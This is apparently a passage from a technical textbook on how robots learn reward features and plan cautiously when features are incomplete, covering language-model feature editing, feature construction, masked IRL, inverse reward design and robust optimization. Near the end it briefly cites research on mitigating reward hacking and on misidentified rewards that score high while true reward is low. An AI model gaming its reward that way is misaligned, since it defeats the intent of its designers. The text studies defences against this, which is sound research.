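Correcting the robot in words takes less effort than giving ten traces. A language model can turn the correction into a feature by writing code that computes it. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model uses the person's demonstrations to propose a feature that the current reward lacks. The learner then fits a new reward and checks whether it explains the demonstrations. The method repeats these two steps.

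This method can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) also repairs the other faults that its language model checks for. After adding any missing feature, the model rewrites the code of features that are too narrow, and then removes irrelevant ones. The order matters because a new feature may itself be too narrow. In simulated navigation tasks, the method that only adds features scored 1.00, the best possible, when the robot lacked a feature, but 0.59 when the robot had a feature that was too narrow.

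The person doesn't need technical knowledge, but the robot must have a good description of its surroundings. The code generalises from laptops to electronics by using text labels that list each object's properties. The robot would not protect a phone without the right label, even if the person's instruction was clear.

The method also treats a sentence as evidence about which features matter, but not how much. "Never go near the baby" and "try to avoid the rug" would each add a feature, but the method would ignore the difference in strength. The weights still come from demonstrations, so the weight on the baby feature will be underspecified if no demonstration involves a choice between going near the baby and keeping away.

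## Having software construct or select the features

Teaching a robot features one at a time requires a person's attention for each one. Software can instead build features from simpler measurements or pick them from a long list of candidates. Early methods relied on the demonstrations alone. More recent ones use language models, which add general knowledge about what people tend to care about.

### Combining simple conditions

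In the cup example, an algorithm could join two simple conditions, "above the laptop" and "close to the person", with "and" to build a feature for steps that meet both.

Ratliff and colleagues added feature construction to maximum margin planning in 2007. Their method fits weights to the existing features, then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to tell states on the demonstrated path from states on the planner's current path. The tree's output becomes a new feature, and the cycle repeats, a process called boosting.

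*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) starts from a large collection of simple component features and alternates between two steps. The first finds a reward over all states that explains the demonstrations and stays close to what the current features can express. The second fits a regression tree to that reward, leaving out components that don't help predict it. Each branch of the tree is a conjunction, such as "above the laptop and not close to the person", and the branches become the next set of features.

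They compared the two approaches on a simulated highway. The demonstrator in the table drove fast but avoided speeding in the right lane.

| Method | What it does with features | Actions mispredicted | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | – | 0% | 2.41 |
| Levine and colleagues | Builds and selects | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Boosted maximum margin planning | Only adds | 27.2% | 1.07 |
| Maximum margin planning | Keeps fixed | 27.0% | 1.07 |
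| Abbeel and Ng | Keeps fixed | 38.6% | 1.05 |

Boosting didn't help because it never removes a feature, and irrelevant features overwhelmed it. When the researchers started it with only a speed feature, which they knew mattered, the car's average speed matched the demonstrator's, but the car still sometimes sped in the right lane.

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a model in which similar states have similar rewards. It measures similarity as

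c × exp( −½ Σ a_i (φ_i(s) − φ_i(s′))² )

where c sets the overall scale and a_i is the relevance of feature i. The method learns both from the demonstrations, and a feature whose relevance is near zero has almost no effect.

The Gaussian process method was tested on a grid of coloured objects where only two colours affected the reward. With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned reward led to behaviour as good as the true reward produced. Linear maximum entropy fitting improved with more data but still did worse, because no weighted sum of the distances to the objects could express the reward. However, the Gaussian process's search for the best fit can get stuck, and the designer gets relevance scores instead of weights. These scores show that a feature matters but not whether more of it is good.

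### A construction algorithm step by step

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) presents a method that builds features a person can read. The designer supplies M yes-or-no atomic features. A composite feature is a conjunction in which each atomic feature appears as is, appears negated, or is absent, so there are up to 3^M composites. The reward is a weighted sum of the composites, and the demonstrator is modeled as Boltzmann-rational in each action.

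The algorithm keeps a guess about the composites and their weights and changes it at random, favouring guesses that make the demonstrations more probable. Let L be the probability of the demonstrations under a guess.

1. For each atomic feature, decide at random whether the composites may use it. If u other atomic features are in use, the odds are L with the feature times (b₁ + u), against L without it times (b₂ + M − u). The designer sets b₁ and b₂ to control how many atomic features the reward uses.
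2. For each atomic feature in each composite, choose between the plain and the negated form in proportion to L.
3. For each composite that already contains n other atomic features, decide whether to include this one. The odds are L with it times n, against L without it times (M − n), which favours short conjunctions.
4. For each atomic feature, propose a random number of new composites, α/M on average, with random weights. Accept them with probability min(1, new L / old L).
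5. Propose a small random change to each weight. Accept it by the same rule, after multiplying each L by the prior probability of the weight.
6. Repeat many times and average the resulting rewards.

Every new value of L requires solving the planning problem again, so the method is expensive in large environments.

The cup example shows a limit of step 4. None of the four routes has a step that is both above the laptop and close to the person, so adding that conjunction leaves L unchanged. The algorithm would always accept the conjunction, whatever weight it drew.

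### Constructed features against fixed ones

Choi and Kim tested the method on 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis. They supplied 18 atomic features for road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way streets and turn angles. The other methods that learn or set weights used fixed features like these.

| Method | Turns predicted | Share of route distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
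| Maximum entropy, fixed features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Weights set by counting features | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Bayesian IRL, fixed features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Constructed features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Bayesian IRL is the fairest comparison because it uses the same model of the driver. Constructing features improved its route prediction by 1.8 percentage points, but the two figures being compared have standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7, so part of the gain may be chance. Fixed features had already given a 14-point improvement over predicting that drivers take the shortest path.

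The method returned nine features, some of which capture interactions between road type and turn. A hard left turn on a highway has a penalty of at least 4.89, while a soft right, which usually means taking an exit, can have a penalty as low as 0.51. If roads and turns had separate weights, the difference in penalty between the two turns would have to be the same on every kind of road.

The list is readable but easy to misread, because several features can apply to the same road. The weights of −0.27 on highways and −0.11 on primary streets don't by themselves show that drivers prefer primary streets. A two-way primary street also triggers a feature for roads that are neither highways nor one-way, which brings its total to at least −0.52. Highways score lower than these streets only when their speed limit is above 40 miles per hour, which adds another −1.38.

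The software can also include an irrelevant feature. On a grid of coloured objects like the earlier one, Choi and Kim's method needed only four features, while the 2010 method produced 21. The true reward depended on two colours, but two of the four features involved a third. In one kind of location, the true penalty was always the same, but the learned penalty was 18.8 near an object of the third colour and 11.0 otherwise.

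Conjunctions suit yes-or-no conditions. For continuous measurements such as speed, *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses polynomials of the state variables as candidate features. It selects among the candidates using the correlation between their totals over each trajectory and the trajectory's probability. If the candidates include speed and its square, matching the averages of both also matches how much the speed varies.

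### Asking a language model for features

An algorithm given only the demonstrations can't distinguish a feature that caused the demonstrator's behavior from one that fits it equally well by coincidence. A language model can often rule out the coincidental feature, such as a coffee cup's distance from an apple, which few people care about.

The method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* gives a language model the person's demonstration and the best trajectory under the current reward. It asks the model for the one feature that best explains why the demonstration is better, and the learner then refits the reward weights.

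One test used a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee cup. Once learning was finished, the researchers moved the laptop or the person and scored the robot's trajectory from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| How the robot got its reward | Laptop moved | Person moved |
|---|---|---|
| Features proposed one at a time, weights fitted | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Features proposed all at once, weights fitted | 0.54 | 0.50 |
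| Features and weights both from the language model | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Reward fitted to the raw state | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| No reward, random trajectory | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Contrasting trajectories helped a great deal for the laptop, but for the person it did no better than having the language model write the whole reward. Without the contrast, the model tended to list many irrelevant features. The problem was worse on a real robot in a cluttered room, where the list included the robot's position relative to every object.

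In the experiments, the researchers decided when to stop adding features by comparing trajectories using the true features, which a designer doesn't have. They suggest asking a person to judge instead.

Other work also finds that a single request is a poor way to get a feature list. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has language models compare items in pairs and give reasons, which a statistical model then combines. This method recovered the right features significantly better than asking for them directly, even when the model asked was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Its features also overlapped less. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a single prompt that rewrote the whole feature set scored from 0.64 to 0.99, depending on the scenario.

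A language model can also write the entire reward. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with evolutionary search to produce reward code from expert trajectories. Policies trained with this code performed well in tasks that included controlling simulated bodies and operating Android apps. A designer can read the code, but has no fixed list of features to review before fitting starts.

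### Filtering out what doesn't matter

A language model can also remove irrelevant features instead of proposing new ones. Merker and colleagues use one this way before they look for neglected features. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) apply this to raw measurements. Their robot arm's state is 19 numbers that describe the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of a table, a laptop and a person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

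A neural network then learns the reward from demonstrations. The simplest way to use the marks is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, which is called hard masking. Hwang and colleagues instead add random noise to each irrelevant number and penalise the network if its reward changes:

λ × Σ | R(state with noise in one irrelevant number) − R(state) |

The sum covers every irrelevant number in every demonstrated state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. On a real robot arm, the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available was 45% smaller with the masked reward than without masks. With perfect masks, it was 59% smaller.

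The masks were less accurate when instructions were vague, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". A second language model generated clarifications of these instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, and its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction | Share of kept numbers that mattered | Share of numbers that mattered and stayed in |
|---|---|---|
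| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Given clear instructions, the model kept every relevant number and some irrelevant ones. It dropped about a tenth of the relevant numbers when the instructions were vague, and clarification didn't fix this.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* measured how often the language model GPT-4o made mistakes when editing a feature list. Over 105 trials for each operation, the model made the wrong decision 8.6% of the time when adding features, 5.7% when broadening them and 3.8% when removing them. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one error. GPT-4o is from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

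### When the filter drops something the person cares about

Hard masking did poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. It sets masked numbers to zero, so the network can't learn to use a wrongly masked one however much data it has. Hwang and colleagues' penalty was more robust because the network can still use a wrongly masked number if doing so improves the fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty.

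In the cup example, suppose a language model wrongly marks person exposure as irrelevant, and the learner has unlimited demonstrations from the noisy person with β = 1. Hard masking then has the same effect as leaving the feature out. The learner gives length and laptop exposure positive weights, and routes B and D tie.

With noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the penalty in a linear reward is λ/2 times the size of the masked weight per step. At λ = 0.1, the fitted weights are (−0.06, −0.33, −0.47), which have the right signs and make B the best route, but are in the wrong proportions. When λ exceeds about 0.42, the weight on person exposure is zero and the result is the same as with hard masking. A designer who trusts the language model less should therefore choose a smaller λ.

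This protection depends on the demonstrations containing evidence about the masked feature. A language model's mistake does the most harm when the demonstrator also neglected the feature, because then the data contain no evidence against the mask.

A reward learner that relies on a language model would benefit from knowing when the model is unsure. *GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to infer the intent behind demonstrations, so that a reward learned with one object extends to others. On more than 50 new objects, it worked better than comparing objects by appearance or description. But the inferred intent could be too broad or too narrow in unpredictable ways, and the method doesn't yet generalize more cautiously when it is uncertain.

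### Where the assumptions should come from

Some researchers think designers should stop writing features by hand, because it takes a lot of work and rules out too many possible rewards. The coloured-object experiments support this view, since no weights on the supplied distances could express even a fairly simple reward. Google's results also support it, because giving every road segment its own weight predicted drivers' exact routes better than general road features did.

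Others reply that a reward learned from raw states picks up accidental correlations unless the data are large and varied. In the coffee-cup test, the reward fitted to the raw state did no better than a random trajectory once the laptop had moved. The advantage of taught features over deep networks also supports this view. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features, noisy answers and partly hidden states can all worsen a reward learned from preferences. Optimising such a reward led the robot into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

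Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how much data designers have. Google could learn a separate weight for a road because many drivers had used it, while a person teaching a robot arm may give only a few demonstrations. With little data, a short feature list still seems the better choice, even if software helps to write it. Small feature sets are also useful outside robotics. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a small set of features to learn a reward for a language model's responses from expert demonstrations. The reward improved both a base model and one already trained on demonstrations.

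Software that constructs or selects features replaces some of the designer's assumptions with others. Choi and Kim assume that an expert has supplied every relevant atomic feature. The Gaussian process method relies on rewards varying smoothly with the features, unless the designer picks a different measure of similarity. Hwang and colleagues' masks can select only from the 19 numbers in the state. Someone still has to check whether these assumptions suit the task, and good behaviour alone does not show that they do.

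*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* gives the example of a robot that has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop. A phone lies where the laptop is, so the robot avoids both, and the user is satisfied. But the feature list contains only the laptop, so when somebody takes the laptop away, the robot no longer avoids the phone. The designer could have found the problem earlier by reading the feature list or by testing the robot with a phone and no laptop.

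## Acting cautiously when the features may be incomplete

A robot often has to act before anyone knows whether its features are complete. It can plan with a range of possible rewards instead of a single one, and avoid routes that would be bad under some of them. To do this, it needs a way to tell which feature weights are still uncertain.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who writes a reward by hand for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the reward on dirt and grass but never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that encounters lava may then drive through it.

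A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one only through the behaviour it produces in the environments the designer had in mind.

The cup's designer could make the same mistake. Suppose they test the robot in the usual room when nobody is sitting there, and write the weights (−1, −1, 0). Route C then has five steps and no exposure of either kind, so the robot takes C, which is the right choice in an empty room. When somebody sits down, the stated weights still give totals of −5 for C and −6 for B, so the robot takes C again, although C's true total is now −7.

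### Which weights remain possible

Let v be the stated weights, w the true weights, and μ(v) the expected feature totals of the behaviour that v produces in the training environment. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ(v))

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

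P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·μ(v)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w·μ(v′)) over every reward v′ that the designer could have written.

Suppose β = 1 and the cup's designer had only two rewards to choose from, one that leads to route A in the empty room and one that leads to route C. A designer with the true weights would choose the second 88% of the time. A designer who didn't mind laptop exposure would choose it only 27% of the time, because A is shorter. That choice is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if the designer minds laptop exposure. But neither route involves person exposure in an empty room, so the choice is equally likely whatever the designer thinks of it, and the learner can't infer anything about person exposure from the zero the designer gave that feature.

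The method also discounts the numbers that the designer thought about. In the empty room, the weights (−1, −0.4, 0) and (−1, −5, 0) also send the robot along C, so the stated −1 for laptop exposure is evidence only that a unit of exposure is at least a third as bad as a unit of length.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of rewards and plans with each. The other replaces Z(w) with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β, which turns the problem into maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The learner computes the behavior that the stated reward produces in the training environment and treats it as β demonstrations. With β = 10, it would fit the cup's weights as if it had seen ten demonstrations of route C in an empty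 room.

### Planning for the worst case

A planner that maximises the average reward would ignore the uncertainty that the learner calculated. If the weight on person exposure is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its average is 0 and the robot takes C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across those samples.

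The answer depends on the baseline that the planner compares each trajectory with. The table shows each route's worst case over the three possible weights on person exposure, with the other two weights fixed at −1.

| Route | Worst total | Worst difference from B | Worst difference from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | −1 | −4 |
| B | −6 | 0 | −3 |
| C | −7 | −1 | 0 |
| D | −10 | −4 | −3 |

A planner that compares routes by their totals, or by their differences from B, chooses B. If it uses differences from C instead, it chooses C, because every other route might be worse than C under some weights. For example, if the person likes having the cup nearby, B is worth three points less than C.

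Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines: the starting state, the feature totals from training, and a measure of the total reward available in the environment. The training totals worked best, which they attribute to how similar their training and test maps were. In the cup example, the training totals are (5, 0, 0), the totals for C in an empty room, and using them as the baseline leads to choosing B.

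The planner can also pick the worst weights separately for each step. Suppose the person always sat at the laptop during the designer's tests. The weights (−1, −2, 0), (−1, −1, −1) and (−1, 0, −2) would then all fit. Now suppose the person has moved, and a three-step route has one step above the laptop and another close to the person. The route totals −5 under any of these weights. But a planner that picks the worst weights for each step subtracts 2 points for the laptop and 2 for the person, which gives −7, so it prefers B.

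Despite this, the step-by-step version was much more reliable in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because they had only a limited number of weight samples. The whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, whereas the step-by-step version can use a different sample for each kind.

### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the robot in a simulated grid and counted how often it entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps.

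In the first two tests, the robot had ready-made features. One test gave it an indicator for lava that was always zero in training. In the other, two sensors each classified the terrain, and they always agreed in training. In the test maps, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. Any split of the weight between the sensors fits the training behaviour, so the cautious robot headed for terrain that both sensors classified as the target. In both tests it entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally.

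The harder tests had no indicator for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain. The simulated designer assigned rewards of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, and fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. Many other weights on the 50 numbers would have led to the same behaviour in training, and some heavily penalised cells that looked like lava. The cautious robot therefore avoided lava about as well as it had with ready-made features.

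All methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then defined the reward in terms of its output. The classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as a target, which would attract the robot to it.

No human designers took part, so the experiments don't show whether real mistakes in reward design follow the model.

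### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

Inverse reward design learns only which behaviour is best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Its user would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, the best one available. Her adjustments show nothing about her preference on overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picked one.

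Their method asks her to choose between two rewards that give no weight to stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would never buy either, but choosing the second shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

The learner picks the question with the highest expected information gain, as in the earlier work on comparing trajectories. It can offer the designer a short list of complete rewards, or fix most of the weights and ask the designer to set the remaining one to three. Mindermann and colleagues argue that rewards are easier to search than trajectories, and that a designer can adjust a named weight directly.

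They tested the method on choosing among 100 flights and on navigating a grid, with 20 features in each task. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen short lists led to better behaviour in new environments than inverse reward design with the full set of rewards. Actively selecting the questions improved the results substantially. The full set did better on the first question, since it quickly identifies the best training behaviour.

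In another test, the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features. The learner could still infer it from questions about purely linear rewards, as long as it considered rewards with interactions possible. A learner that wrongly assumed a linear reward performed badly, and asking more questions made it more confident without making up for the missing features.

These designers were simulated too, and they answered with exactly the amount of noise the learner assumed. Like comparisons between trajectories, the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment.

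The remedy is again to change the environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a system that searches for environments where the current reward would do badly and queries the designer about them. Robotics experts confirmed that the environments it found led to undesirable behaviour. But the system needs a realistic distribution of environments to search, and it could show the cup's designer an occupied room only if that distribution included people.

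A designer can also write a separate reward for each environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) treat each of these rewards as evidence about a common true reward. They found that writing separate rewards was faster and easier than writing one reward for all the environments, and that it produced better rewards. The method worked best when each environment posed a simpler problem than all of them combined.

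### When no weights explain what a person does

Low confidence can also come from a person's behaviour, when the estimated β is low for every weight vector. Bobu and colleagues describe three responses and suggest where each is suitable.

The robot can stop and ask for clarification, which suits tasks it shares with a person, such as carrying an object together. Of the three options, only this one can lead directly to a new feature. However, it interrupts the task, and a threshold that is too high will cause needless interruptions.

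The robot can ignore the input and carry on, which suits a robot that works near people and is occasionally pushed. But if somebody pushes it away from a wet patch on route A and it has no feature for wetness, it will return to that route and cross the wet floor.

The third response is to keep every explanation but multiply its reward by its β when planning. Suppose the learner in the cup example thinks the person is equally likely to care only about length (β = 2) or only about the laptop (β = 0.5). Without the multiplication, the average weights are (−0.5, −0.5, 0) and the robot takes C. Multiplying by β changes the average to (−1, −0.25, 0), and the robot takes A because the length explanation, which fits better, now counts for more.

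This does little when a feature is missing. If β is equally low for all the explanations, multiplying by it doesn't change which route is best. But a low β means the input barely changes the probabilities, so the robot relies mostly on its prior.

The user study of physical corrections didn't compare the three responses. It tested only a softer form of ignoring the input, in which unexplained pushes led to smaller updates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a similar method for reinforcement learning, which weakens updates where the reward is likely to be wrong.

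### How much caution is too much

A worst-case planner avoids anything unfamiliar, whether it is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. In the cup example, if the person wanted the coffee brought close, route D would be worth −2, but the cautious robot would still take route B, which is worth −6.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose how cautious to be. Their planner maximises

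λ × average value + (1 − λ) × average value over the worst cases

where the worst cases are a fixed share of the possible rewards, such as 5%. With the three equally likely weights on person exposure and the worst third as the worst cases, route B scores −6 for any λ. Route C averages −5 and is worth −7 in the worst case, so it scores −7 + 2λ. The robot switches from B to C when λ exceeds one half.

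In one test, a planner had to decide when to replace parts in a factory's ageing machines. Waiting usually cost little but occasionally cost a great deal. With λ = 1, the planner never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the average value but greatly improved the worst cases.

The baseline for measuring reward also affects what a cautious planner does. In a grid of red and white cells, a demonstrator used only white cells, which left the penalty for red ones uncertain. A fully cautious planner that scored paths by total reward took a short cut through one red cell, because the way round was longer and white cells might also carry a penalty. A planner that scored paths by the difference from the demonstrator's reward avoided red altogether. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization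 for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that this second kind of planner can outperform the demonstrator, because it imitates them where the weights are uncertain and improves on them where the weights are well known.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, set the level of caution with r, the correlation between the stated and true rewards over the states that an existing reference policy visits. The planner prepares for the worst reward with that correlation, so a lower r means more caution. In a traffic simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −1,004. The planner scored −750 at r = 0.3, but −1,428 at r = 0.1 and −1,359 at r = 0.8, so both too much and too little caution made it worse than the policy it was supposed to improve. The best r can't be found in a principled way without knowing the true reward,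 and Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value.

### Features the system cannot measure

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a cautious planner considers the wrong features. One of their planners assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and plans for the worst possible weights. Another does not assume this. They compared both with an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. The table gives each policy's value under the worst linear reward, with the reference policy set to zero. The unseen feature was commuting time in the traffic simulation and political cost in the pandemic simulation.

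| Planner | Traffic, known features | Traffic, with unseen feature | Pandemic, known features | Pandemic, with unseen feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| No assumption about features | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear in known features | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

The linear planner beat the reference policy in the worst case only when its features were complete. With incomplete features, it still did better than the planner without features in the pandemic simulation, and it earned more true reward in both simulations. An incomplete feature list can still be worth using, but the worst case calculated from it may be too optimistic.

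The planner without features assumes nothing about the reward in states that the reference policy never visits. Those states could be arbitrarily bad, so the planner has to avoid them all.

The raw-observation experiment with lava still needed features that could distinguish lava. Nobody had given the robot an indicator for it, but the 50 numbers differed for lava, so a linear reward on them could penalise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had seen only the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no linear reward would have represented the true one well.

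If none of the cup robot's measurements responds to water, a wet route and an otherwise identical dry one have the same total reward under every weight vector. The worst-case planner then treats them as equally safe, however cautious the designer makes it.
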